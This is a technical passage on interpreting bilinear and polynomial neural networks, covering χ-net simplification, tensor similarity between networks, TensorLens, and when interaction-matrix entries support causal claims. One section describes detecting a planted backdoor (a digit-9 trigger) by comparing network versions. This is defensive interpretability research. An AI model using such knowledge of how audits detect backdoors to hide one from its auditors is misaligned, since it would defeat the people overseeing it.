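Eigenvectors simplify the matrix for one output of one layer. To simplify a stack of layers, *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) introduces the χ-net, short for "compositionally and hierarchically interpretable network". It consists of a linear map from pixels to activations, L bilinear layers with biases, and a linear map to the outputs. We can draw it as a tree with the output at the root. Each bilinear layer multiplies two copies of the vector below it, so every branch splits in two at each layer, and the 2ᴸ tips are copies of the input. Nodes at the same level share weights.

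The size of a layer's weights doesn't show how much they matter, since later layers may discard one direction and amplify another. Dooms and colleagues therefore rank the directions between layers by their contribution to the whole tree.

1. Orthogonalisation goes from the input to the output. It flattens each layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then factors the matrix as *RQ*, where the rows of *Q* are perpendicular and have length 1. *Q* becomes the new layer, and the next layer absorbs *R* into both of its inputs. By the end, all the differences in scale have moved into the final output map.
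2. Diagonalisation goes back from the output to the input. At each connection between layers, it computes a Gram matrix *G*. For a direction *v* of length 1, *v*ᵀ*Gv* is the squared size of the part of the full tensor that passes through *v*. The eigenvectors of *G* are therefore directions ranked by their importance to the whole network. Each Gram matrix follows from the one above it, so the calculation never needs the full tensor.
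3. Truncation drops the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and shrinks the layers on both sides of the connection.

Only truncation changes the function, and its error has a bound. A tree with *L* layers has 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 connections, or 15 for three layers. To keep the relative error of the full tensor below ε in the three-layer case, we can discard up to ε²/15 of the squared size at each connection. For an error of 10%, that is about 0.07%. This share should be measured against the sum of the eigenvalues. The paper squares the eigenvalues first, which understates the share of the small ones, so its condition is too lenient. The bound applies to the weights, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

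They trained χ-nets to read house numbers and compared them with ReLU networks of the same depth. A linear model gets only 23% right.

| Layers | Highest order | χ-net accuracy | ReLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The χ-nets are 1.5 to 2.2 points behind at every depth, although the abstract describes the accuracy as equal. The table also shows that, on this task, moving from single pixels to pairs adds about 61 points, while moving from pairs to products of 16 adds 2.7. Some of those 2.7 points may come from the deeper networks having more weights rather than from higher orders.

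In the three-layer network, whose activation vectors have 256 entries, truncation removed about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop in accuracy. Analyzing each layer separately would not have revealed this, since an ordinary singular value decomposition of the individual layers gave 83 to 229 effective dimensions at the connections, compared with 2 to 13 for the new algorithm.

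In the simplified network, interactions with the constant made up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers, so those layers mostly add features together and the last layer does most of the multiplying. Although the network could use products of eight pixels, it behaves much like a single bilinear layer applied to linear features of the image. This allowed Dooms and colleagues to trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they look like digits. They don't report how accurate the network would be without the products in its first two layers, so the remaining 10% could still matter for some images.

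The algorithm's memory use grows with the cube of the layer's width. For a layer as wide as those in Llama 3 8B, the flattened tensor would have about 69 billion entries. The directions the algorithm finds are also perpendicular by construction, so they can blend features in the same way as eigenvectors.

### Comparing two networks from their weights

The layered form also lets us compare whole networks. The tensor similarity that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used to detect a backdoor is a cosine between two networks' tensors. If the networks compute *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*), it is defined as

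E[*a*(*x*)·*b*(*x*)] / √(E[|*a*(*x*)|²] E[|*b*(*x*)|²]),

where E is the average over inputs whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. No sampling is necessary, because the averages follow from the weights. For single outputs with interaction matrices *Q* and *R*, the numerator is

2 Σᵢⱼ *Q*ᵢⱼ*R*ᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ *Q*ᵢᵢ)(Σᵢ *R*ᵢᵢ).

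For example, the matrices of *x*₁² and *x*₂² share no nonzero entries, so the first part is 0. The second part is 1. Each function has an average square of 3, so the similarity is 1/3. It is positive because neither output is ever negative.

For deeper networks, the paper gives a recursive method that keeps a table comparing the activations of one network with those of the other. At the input, the table is the identity matrix. For a hidden unit with weight vectors *w* and *v* in one network and a unit with *w*′ and *v*′ in the other, the next entry is

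(*w*·*w*′)(*v*·*v*′) + (*w*·*v*′)(*v*·*w*′),

with each dot product weighted by the previous table. Multiplying by the two output matrices completes the layer. The tables never have more rows or columns than the layers have units, even if the networks multiply thousands of inputs together.

This shortcut doesn't quite compute the cosine defined above. It leaves out the second part of the numerator. It also allows for swapping the two inputs of a layer but not for regrouping inputs across layers, which would require the full tensor. For example, (*x*₁*x*₂)(*x*₃*x*₄) and (*x*₁*x*₃)(*x*₂*x*₄) are the same function, but the recursion gives them a similarity of 0. If two deep networks get a score of 1 from the recursion, they compute the same function up to scale, but networks with a low score may do so too.

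The backdoor experiment described earlier used a one-layer network, where regrouping can't arise. The researchers grouped versions of the network by whether they came before or after the backdoor. They measured separation as the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity across the groups. Tensor similarity separated the groups better than comparisons of raw weights or of outputs on clean images, and using only the slice for the digit 9 separated them better still. An auditor could compare all ten slices without knowing which digit the attacker had chosen. But the method requires an earlier version of the network, which someone who receives only the finished model may not have.

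A second experiment on house numbers tested whether the slices can locate a known change. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed 9 from the training data and later put it back. After the removal, the slice for 9 resembled its versions from before the network learned 9. Raw weights and outputs showed the change much less clearly.

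The only deeper network in the paper is a small language model with two bilinear attention layers and no MLPs. Across 101 versions saved during training, tensor similarity showed several sharp transitions, while the other measures mostly separated the earliest versions from the rest. The paper doesn't identify what changed at those transitions. This result is weaker evidence than the backdoor result because there was no planted change to check the method against.

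Real inputs are also not Gaussian. To check whether this matters, the researchers trained one-layer networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine different distributions. For eight of the distributions, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs. For the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. That number is almost never the second-highest, so many of the weights had no influence on the answer but still counted towards tensor similarity. Language models may have many such weights, as the interference weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest.

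Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show more thoroughly that a change can be detected than that it can be traced to the components that caused it. Knowing that the slice for 9 changed narrows the search but doesn't identify a black diamond as the cause.

### Ordinary transformers, one input at a time

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* discusses bilinear MLPs alongside TensorLens, a method for ordinary transformers, but the tensors in the two cases represent very different things. In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) run the model on a text and record every number that makes it nonlinear: the attention weights, the normalisation factors, and the ratio of output to input for each activation function. Holding these numbers fixed makes every part of the model linear, so multiplying the parts together gives one linear map for the whole transformer.

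The map is a tensor with four axes, two for the position and vector entry of the output and two for those of the input. It contains no products of features, because each entry multiplies a single input number, and the results sum to the output, apart from biases. The interactions between features are hidden in the recorded numbers. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the tensor could show how much "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not which features in the query and key directed attention to it.

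A different text has different attention weights, so it needs a new tensor. The function *x*² illustrates the error from reusing the old tensor. At *x* = 3, the ratio of output to input is 3, so the map is 3*x*. This correctly gives 9 at *x* = 3, but at *x* = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. Atad and colleagues prove that the error for a changed input is at most the size of the change times the norm of the map, plus the change in the model's own output. In this example, the bound is 3 + 7 = 10 and the actual error is 4. The bound guarantees little for inputs that aren't very close to the original.

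The tensor is still useful for ranking tokens. Atad and colleagues masked up to 30% of a model's input, starting with the highest-ranked tokens, and measured how much the final activations changed. On an image classifier, their best version scored above 0.82, while eight ways of combining attention matrices all scored below 0.6. Results for text-generating models were less clear. In another test, they averaged the tensors of three examples of a relation, such as the one between "teacher" and "school", and applied the average to new words. For most relations, the average predicted the model's answers better than an earlier linear method did, so the tensors carry over to some extent between very similar prompts. The tensor's size grows with the square of both the text length and the vector length, and the largest models they tested had about a billion parameters.

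### When pairs are enough

Pairs of features can explain a deep polynomial model exactly, at any depth, if we pair the features that each layer receives. The product of four at the start of this section then becomes three pairs, two in the first layer and one in the second. This is usually easier to understand than a list of products of four, but it requires readable features at every layer, and errors grow from layer to layer. For example, if a dictionary recovers 90% of the input's extent along some direction and three successive layers each square the result, the explanation accounts for 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the output.

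Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, object that layers are an implementation choice and needn't match the real steps of a computation. If we explain each layer separately, we can miss structure that spans several, like the two opposite entries that cancelled through the skip connection. They propose restructuring the model into simpler parts while preserving its function, and counting the complexity of both the parts and the wiring between them. Splitting the parts further makes each one simpler but leaves more connections for a person to follow. They illustrate this with a small invented classifier and don't test it on a trained model.

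Explaining the output through pairs of the model's original inputs should work well when the early layers are nearly linear, as in the three-layer χ-net. It fails completely for the function *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ when each input is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Two bilinear layers can compute this function exactly, but it has no correlation with any single input or the product of any two, so the best pairwise approximation is zero everywhere.

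One way to look for such cases is to measure whether a pair's effect depends on its context. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) computes the mixed second difference of two input variables while *m* others are present, then averages it over different choices of those *m*. In a purely pairwise function, this average is the same for every *m*. In *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, with features that are 0 or 1, the mixed difference of the first two is 0 when the third is absent and 1 when it is present. If the average varies with *m*, the model uses interactions among three or more variables. A constant average doesn't rule them out, because differences between contexts can cancel.

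Some researchers deliberately limit their models to interactions between pairs. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) trains agents that choose actions by adding up scores for individual concepts and pairs of concepts. With ten concepts, each action has 56 components instead of the 1,024 needed for all combinations. The paper presents the limit as a trade-off and doesn't claim that higher-order interactions are absent. Because the limit is part of the model, the individual and pair scores account for each action's full score. Applying the same limit to an already trained model would discard any higher-order interactions it had learned.

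*PolySAE* keeps products of three features because a third feature can change what a pair means. Its examples were selected, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are. How much of the output depends on them can only be determined by measurements on trained language models, which a later section covers. Sparsity helps less with larger products than with pairs. If 30 features are active on a token, they form 465 products of two but 40,920 products of four, counting repeats. A model that relies on products of four is therefore easier to read as pairs of pairs, if someone can say what the intermediate pairs represent.

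## When a matrix entry is a causal claim

Suppose a model predicts "good" after "not", and the interaction matrix of one of its layers has a large entry for a negation feature and a feature for something unpleasant. If we say that the model predicted "good" because of this pair, we are making a claim about what it would have predicted without the pair. The entry is a coefficient in a sum, so it supports this claim only if changing the features changes the output in the way the claim implies.

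In an intervention, we set a quantity inside the model to a value we choose, then compute everything that depends on it as usual. An ablation is an intervention that removes a feature by setting it to a baseline, which is a value that represents the feature's absence, usually zero or the feature's average.

Removing one feature can't isolate a pair, because the effect includes what the feature does by itself and with every other feature. We need four runs: one with everything in place, one without feature *i*, one without feature *j*, and one without either. The mixed second difference combines them:

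*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*₋ᵢ) − *F*(*x*₋ⱼ) + *F*(*x*₋ᵢ₋ⱼ),

where *F* is the output and *x*₋ᵢ is the input with feature *i* at its baseline. The result is the effect of feature *i* when *j* is present minus its effect when *j* is absent.

### What four runs recover from a quadratic

When *F*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Qx* and the baseline is zero, the mixed second difference equals 2*Q*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, the pair's interaction contribution. To prove this, we sort the terms of the sum by which of the two features they contain.

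- Terms with neither feature have the same value in all four runs, and the signs +, −, −, + cancel them.
- Terms with *i* but not *j* appear in the full run and in the run without *j*, which have opposite signs, so they cancel.
- Terms with *j* but not *i* cancel in the same way.
- The two terms with both features, *Q*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ and *Q*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ, appear only in the full run, so they remain.

Linear terms and constants cancel too, so the result also holds for layers with biases. One example is the output 4*x*₁*x*₂ − *x*₂² + 2*x*₁*x*₃ on the input (1, 1, 1).

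| Features removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 |

The mixed second difference is 5 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = 4, which is the contribution of the pair *x*₁*x*₂.

Removing feature *i* alone lowers the output by

*Q*ᵢᵢ*x*ᵢ² + 2Σ_{*j*≠*i*} *Q*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ,

its self term plus all of its pair terms. If we add up these effects over all features, we count every pair twice. In the example, removing each feature separately lowers the output by 6, 3 and 2. The total of 11 exceeds the output by 6, which is the sum of the two pair contributions, 4 and 2.

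Switching a feature on by itself has a different effect on the output from removing it while the other features stay on. If all features start at zero and we switch on only feature *i*, the output changes by *Q*ᵢᵢ*x*ᵢ², with no contribution from the pair terms. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) calls this the standalone effect, and calls the effect of removing the feature the in-context effect. For a quadratic, the difference between the two is the total of the feature's pair contributions, so two measurements per feature show how much it interacts in total but not which features it interacts with.

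The same gap affects activation patching, a common method that replaces a component's activations in one run with those from a run on another prompt. Researchers can either replace the component's activations in the original run or insert its original activations into a run on the altered prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that these two procedures measure different things. Their results differ by a mixed second difference between the component and everything that bypasses it. Most studies replace activations in the original run, so their scores for single components already include interactions.

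Vaidyanathan and colleagues also work out what happens when we remove a whole group. In general, the total effect is the sum of the single effects plus a correction for every pair, triple and larger subset. A quadratic output needs only the pair corrections, so single and pair ablations are enough to predict every larger one. (Their pair correction has the opposite sign to the mixed second difference, so an AND gate gives a negative value.)

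We need the joint run however thoroughly we test single features. Starting from the input (1, 1), compare the AND gate *x*₁*x*₂ with the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1. If we change only *x*₁, both functions equal *x*₁, and if we change only *x*₂, both equal *x*₂, so testing one feature at a time can't distinguish them. They differ only when we change both features. With both at zero, the AND gate gives 0 and the sum gives −1.

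Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study how much experiments miss when they change one component at a time. They consider components whose outputs depend linearly on one another, apart from a constant. By their formula, changing *k* components one at a time leaves *k*(*k* − 1)/2 coefficients of a general quadratic undetermined, one for each pair. For cubic functions, this misses 30.0% of the independent coefficients with two components and 71.4% with five.

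### The argument and its premises

The step from a matrix entry to a cause can now be written as an argument.

1. The layer's output along the chosen direction equals *x*ᵀ*Qx*.
2. We can change each feature without changing the others.
3. Nothing before the layer reacts to the change.
4. The effect on the layer's output survives the later layers.
5. The baseline and the output scale suit the question.

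If all five premises hold, the pair causes a change of 2*Q*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ in the model's output. The algebra is the safest premise. It holds for every input to a bilinear layer, including inputs that an intervention creates. But for an approximation to a gated or ReLU layer, the algebra is only as accurate as the approximation, and an intervention can easily move the input to where the fit is poor.

Even an exact entry describes only one trained model. In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) trained two models of insurance claims on separate parts of a dataset. The interaction between a vehicle's age and its region was the fifth strongest in the first model, but the second model reproduced only 3% of the pattern. The interaction was part of how the first model computed its predictions, but it was poor evidence about insurance claims.

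### Changing one feature at a time

We can vary *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ freely in the algebra, but some combinations of values may never occur when the model runs on real inputs. For example, a large interaction weight can connect two features that never fire together. On every real input at least one of them is already zero, so removing it does nothing and the mixed second difference is zero. If we switch both on by hand, the output includes the full interaction effect.

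Both results are causal facts. The pair explains none of the model's actual predictions, but its weight still describes what an unusual input, such as a backdoor trigger, could do. The interaction measure for weight components in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes typical behaviour. It requires that two components connect to the same neurons and that both are often important, with large activations, at the same position in a text.

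Features that always occur together cause the opposite problem. If *x*₁ always equals *x*₂, then *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₁² are equal on every ordinary input. Removing *x*₂ while keeping *x*₁ would tell them apart, but it creates an input the model never receives. Oh describes two ways to choose a replacement value. Drawing it from the whole dataset can create unrealistic combinations, while drawing it from similar examples keeps the combinations realistic but changes what the test measures.

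In a bilinear layer, unrealistic inputs are less of a problem than usual because we know exactly how the layer responds to them, but later layers may still respond in ways they never do on real text.

When features overlap, the effect of removing one also depends on how we remove it, and the interaction weights predict the effect of subtracting it. Take the layer *x*₁*x*₂ again, with feature directions *f*₁ = (1, 0) and *f*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both with activation 1. The input is (1.6, 0.8) and the output is 1.28. Subtracting *f*₁ leaves (0.6, 0.8) and an output of 0.48, as the feature-basis matrix predicts. Projecting out *f*₁, a common alternative, removes the input's entire component along *f*₁, including the part that comes from *f*₂. That leaves (0, 0.8) and an output of 0.

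### Reactions before the layer

Intervening on an earlier layer, or on the text itself, can change both features at once. Suppose a layer outputs *x*₁² + *x*₂², so its matrix has no entry for the pair. Suppose also that an earlier layer computes *x*₂ by copying *x*₁. On the input (1, 1) the output is 2. If we remove *x*₁ before the copy, *x*₂ also falls to zero and the output is 0. Removing *x*₂ alone gives 1, and removing both gives 0. The mixed second difference is 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1, even though the layer doesn't multiply the two features together.

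Kadu and colleagues distinguish between letting a later component recompute and clamping it (holding it at its original value). Clamping *x*₂ changes the second of the four outputs from 0 to 1, so the mixed second difference becomes 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which agrees with the matrix. We get the same result by intervening at the layer's own input, where the copying has already happened. The claim is then only about how the layer combines the two features, not how one feature produces the other.

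Normalisation can cause the same kind of disagreement even when we intervene right next to the layer. Many transformers apply RMS normalisation before an MLP, dividing the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. Suppose *Q* = diag(1, 0), so the layer outputs the square of the first normalised entry and does not use the second. For nonzero inputs, the output in terms of the original entries is 2*x*₁²/(*x*₁² + *x*₂²).

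| Input before normalisation | Output | Output with the original scale held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The mixed second difference is 1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −1, even though the pair has no entry in the matrix. Removing the second feature shortens the vector, so the normalisation scales up what is left and doubles the output.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) gives the derivative behind this effect. Raising *x*ⱼ changes the normalised value of entry *i* at the rate −γᵢρ³*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*d*, where *d* is the number of entries, ρ is the scaling factor (one over the root mean square) and γᵢ is the learned weight for entry *i*. In the example, where both learned weights are 1, the rate is −½. Features therefore affect one another through the normalisation unless one of them is zero.

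We can hold the scale at its original value, as in the last column, where the mixed second difference is 0. That is a legitimate intervention for studying what the bilinear layer does with its input, but the wrong one for studying what removing the feature does to the model. The choice matters more for larger features. If a feature accounts for a share *p* of the vector's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, removing it without holding the scale fixed multiplies every remaining term by 1/(1 − *p*). A share of 1% changes the other terms by about 1%, but a share of half, as in the table, doubles them.

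### Later layers

The matrix describes one layer, while most questions about causes concern the model's final output. In the simplest case, the rest of the model depends on the layer through a single number *y* = *F*(*x*) and turns it into *G*(*y*). The mixed second derivative of the final output is then

*G*′*F*ᵢⱼ + *G*″*F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ,

where *F*ᵢ is the rate at which *F* changes with feature *i*, *F*ᵢⱼ = 2*Q*ᵢⱼ, and *G*′ and *G*″ are the first and second derivatives of *G*. The first term is the layer's own interaction, which the later layers can strengthen, shrink or reverse. The second is a new interaction, which arises from the two single-feature effects whenever *G* is curved. It can be large even if *Q*ᵢⱼ is zero.

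Later layers can also hide a real interaction by compensating for a removal. Suppose the layer outputs *y* = *x*₁*x*₂, and a later unit adds ReLU(1 − *y*), which raises the total to 1 whenever *y* is below 1. On the input (1, 1), the final output is 1 + 0, and removing either feature or both changes it to 0 + 1. All four runs give 1, so the mixed second difference is zero, although the product supplied the entire output on the original input. Language models have parts that behave somewhat like this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe attention heads in GPT-2 small that matter more after the heads that normally do the same job are removed.

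The usual reply is to freeze the later unit at its original value of 0, which restores the mixed second difference to 1. Freezing the unit measures the pair's direct effect, while leaving it free measures the total effect. The direct effect is more informative for explaining how the model produced this output, but we need the total effect if we want to change the model's behaviour, because a deployed model will compensate for the change.

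We could avoid running the model if we could prove that the later layers change little. Khemais tried to work out part of such a proof for attention, using only the weights to bound how strongly a head responds to a change at one earlier position. The bound held at all 12 sites checked in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, but it was typically about 170,000 times larger than the response found by sampling. Chaining such bounds through several layers would probably make them even looser. For now, we have to measure the effect on the final output.

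### The baseline and the output scale

With a baseline of *b* instead of zero, the mixed second difference of a quadratic becomes

2*Q*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)(*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ).

For the layer *x*₁*x*₂ on the input (3, 2), the pair effect is 6 with a zero baseline, 1 with a baseline of (2, 1), and −1 with a baseline of (4, 1). The interaction weight is ½ in all three cases, but changing the baseline changes how the output is divided between pair effects and single-feature effects. With the baseline (2, 1), *x*₁*x*₂ equals (*x*₁ − 2)(*x*₂ − 1) + *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 2, so most of the original product is now attributed to single features.

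Zero is a natural baseline for a sparse feature, which is off most of the time. It is harder to defend for an entry of the activation vector, which may never be near zero. Activation patching instead uses values from another prompt. Khemais points out that patching measures how much a component differs between two prompts, while ablation measures its level on one. A feature that is equally strong on both prompts has no patching effect, however much the model relies on it.

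The output scale can create an interaction where the model has none. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and two features each add 2 to the logit of the first answer. Their effects on the logit are additive, but the probability is the sigmoid of the logit, which is nonlinear, so the features can interact in their effect on the probability.

| Features present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
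| Both | 4 | 0.982 |
| First only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Second only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

The mixed second difference is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 for the logit, but 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 = −0.28 for the probability. The first feature raises the probability by 38 percentage points on its own but by only 10 when the second is present, because the probability is then already 0.881 and cannot exceed 1. This interaction is the *G*″ term from the formula for later layers, with the sigmoid as *G*.

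Changing the scale can also remove an interaction. If each feature multiplies the odds of an answer, the features interact on the odds scale, but their effects add on the log-odds scale. Researchers differ on which scale to use. For image classification, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* suggests the log-odds of the correct label, and Gao and Sun also work with logits or log-rates. Oh uses predicted probabilities, so Oh's method would find an interaction in the table.

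Logits are better than probabilities for explaining a layer's arithmetic because they are closer to what the layer adds up. As with attention scores, though, only differences between logits affect the probabilities. The difference between two logits corresponds to an output direction, so it has its own interaction matrix. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use may still care about probabilities. In that case the −0.28 is a real effect, but a matrix entry for the pair could not explain it.

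### How other interaction measures compare

Several established measures also assign a number to a pair of features. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the output at one input, and for a quadratic every entry equals 2*Q*ᵢⱼ. Like the interaction weight, it doesn't depend on the features' activations. The mixed second difference adds up the corresponding derivative over all the inputs between the baseline and the actual input:

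∫₀^{*x*ᵢ} ∫₀^{*x*ⱼ} ∂²*F*/∂*s*∂*t* d*t* d*s*,

where *s* and *t* are the values of the two features and the others stay fixed. For a quadratic the derivative is constant, so the integral is 2*Q*ᵢⱼ times *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Khemais, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) all derive versions of this identity for interventions inside a network.

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of the mixed second difference over different sets of the other features present. In a quadratic, this difference doesn't depend on the other features, so the average is again 2*Q*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ. SHAP interaction values, a widely used version, give half of this to each order of the pair, which matches the two entries of the symmetric matrix. The ordinary Shapley value of a feature is its self term plus half of each of its pair terms, so these values sum to the output, unlike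 the effects of removing single features.

Partial dependence sets the two features to chosen values, keeps the other features as they are in real examples, and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this over a grid of values gives a table. Gao and Sun isolate the interaction by subtracting the row and column averages from each entry and adding back the overall average. For a quadratic, the result is 2*Q*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)(*x*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ), where *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ are the features' averages. This is the mixed second difference with the averages as the baseline.

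The table compares the four measures for the pair *x*₁ and *x*₂. The baselines are zero, and the partial-dependence results for the last two functions assume that each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Measure | *x*ᵀ*Qx* | *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ at (1, 1, 1) | ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | 2*Q*₁₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed second difference | 2*Q*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂ | 1 | 1 |
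| Shapley interaction index | 2*Q*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂ | ½ | 1 |
| Partial dependence | 2*Q*₁₂(*x*₁ − *m*₁)(*x*₂ − *m*₂) | ⅛ | ¼ |

The measures differ once the function isn't quadratic. For the product of three features, the mixed second difference is computed with the third feature on, while the Shapley index averages over the third feature being on and off. The ReLU unit computes AND when its features are 0 or 1, but its Hessian at (1, 1) is zero, because the Hessian is zero within any linear piece of a ReLU network.

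Measures that average over data can also give the same number to opposite kinds of logic. Oh's example compares an OR gate with both inputs on and an AND gate with one input off. If each input is on half the time, the Shapley interaction is −¼ in both cases, even though either input makes the other unnecessary in the OR gate, while the missing input in the AND gate stops the other from having any effect. The interaction weights do differ, since *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂ has a weight of −½ and *x*₁*x*₂ a weight of ½.

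Some measures also normalize the interaction. Friedman's *H*² divides the variance due to a pair's interaction by the total variance of the pair's partial-dependence table. Gao and Sun prove that this can reverse the ranking of two pairs. Suppose all features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In 10*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂, the interaction accounts for 4 of the total variance of 204, so the pair scores about 0.02. The pair in *x*₃*x*₄ scores 1, although its interaction coefficient is half as large. *H*² measures how much of a pair's joint effect is interaction, so we shouldn't use it to check the sizes of matrix entries.

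### What a causal explanation must preserve

A complete interaction matrix contains every causal fact about how a bilinear layer responds to its features, but it isn't necessarily a good explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a direct cause as a variable that can change another while all the rest stay fixed at some setting. By this definition, a feature is a direct cause of the output if its row of the matrix has any nonzero entry. In a large dictionary, where overlapping directions give unrelated features nonzero weights, nearly every feature would be a direct cause.

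We therefore need a simpler account that still gets the effects of interventions right. Causal abstraction theory formalizes this requirement with a map that translates the network's states into those of a simpler algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. The match can be exact or approximate (Asiaee, 2026, *Certified Interventional Fidelity*).

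*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses interchange interventions to measure how well an algorithm matches a network. An interchange intervention sets a variable to the value it would have on another input, and the score is the share of cases in which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts. The method can also change several variables at once. An explanation based on pairs needs this, because *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 would pass as an account of the AND gate if the tests changed only one variable at a time.

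This standard is stricter than reproducing the original output. Suppose we shorten a matrix *Q* to *Q̃* by keeping only the largest pairs. After an intervention that changes the input to *x*′, the explanation is wrong by *x*′ᵀ(*Q* − *Q̃*)*x*′. If the dropped pairs contribute 5 and −5 on the original input, they cancel, and *Q̃* gives the right output. If we then remove a feature that belongs to only one of those pairs, the output of *Q̃* is wrong by 5.

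An explanation can get a perfect score and still name the wrong cause. The blog post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model that passes its first input on to the output and ignores the second. If the two inputs are always equal, an abstraction that names the second input as the cause passes the test, because the test intervenes only on an intermediate step. When the inputs differ, the abstraction predicts the wrong output. One commenter suggested attaching the condition *x*₁ = *x*₂ to the explanation. The author replied that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. With an interaction matrix, we can at least check the weights, which show that the second input has no effect.

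The choice of features also affects what an abstraction can show. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map from network to algorithm can be any function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. They also found maps with a perfect score for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. A flexible map can also make an interaction disappear without any change to the network. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are positive and we use log *x*₁ and log *x*₂ as features, the logarithm of the layer's output *x*₁*x*₂ is just their sum.

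Interaction matrices rule out such maps by treating features as linear directions. That restriction is reasonable for a layer that reads its input linearly, but it still leaves many possible dictionaries. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat a match between an algorithm and a network as necessary but not sufficient to show that the network uses the algorithm.

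Kadu and colleagues recommend fixing the coordinates and the class of candidate explanations before looking at the outputs, and recording the internal states that each intervention reaches. For a claim about two components together, they also recommend running all four combinations and repeating them with a different batch size to measure numerical noise. A second difference subtracts numbers that may be nearly equal, so rounding errors alone can make it nonzero.

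## What interventions on trained models have shown

Few published experiments on bilinear models test all four combinations. Most instead change something simpler than a pair, such as a whole eigenvector term or a direction in the input. The table lists the main kinds of test and what each can establish.

| What researchers do | What a success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the parts that the explanation names | These parts are enough for the behaviour | Whether the model needs them |
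| Remove those parts | The model needs them | How they combine |
| Push the input along a direction that the explanation names | The direction can change the output | Whether ordinary inputs use it |
| Remove two features separately and together | The two features interact | Which layer combines them |

### Keeping only the leading eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues ran the first kind of test on their digit classifiers, keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for each digit's logit and measuring accuracy over five training runs. With a handful of eigenvectors per digit, accuracy fell by about 0.01%, or one image in the standard test set of 10,000. Most of the 512 eigenvectors therefore have almost no influence on which digit the model predicts.

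Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so the dropped terms could shift every logit a little without affecting it. Each eigenvector also combines many pixels, so the result supports an explanation based on a few strokes per digit, but not one based on particular pairs of pixels.

In the puzzle with the hidden target image, described earlier, the main eigenvector matched the rule that the puzzle's creator had used to label the images. Two smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit accidents of the training data, and they disappeared under stronger regularisation. The paper calls the main eigenvector sufficient for the task but gives no accuracy for a network reduced to it. The match is still good evidence, because interpretability researchers rarely have a known answer to compare with. However, the rule ignores sign, so a squared overlap fits it unusually well.

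For language models, Pearce and colleagues report only correlations between eigenvector terms and feature activations. They didn't replace a layer's output with the leading terms to see whether the model still predicted the same words.

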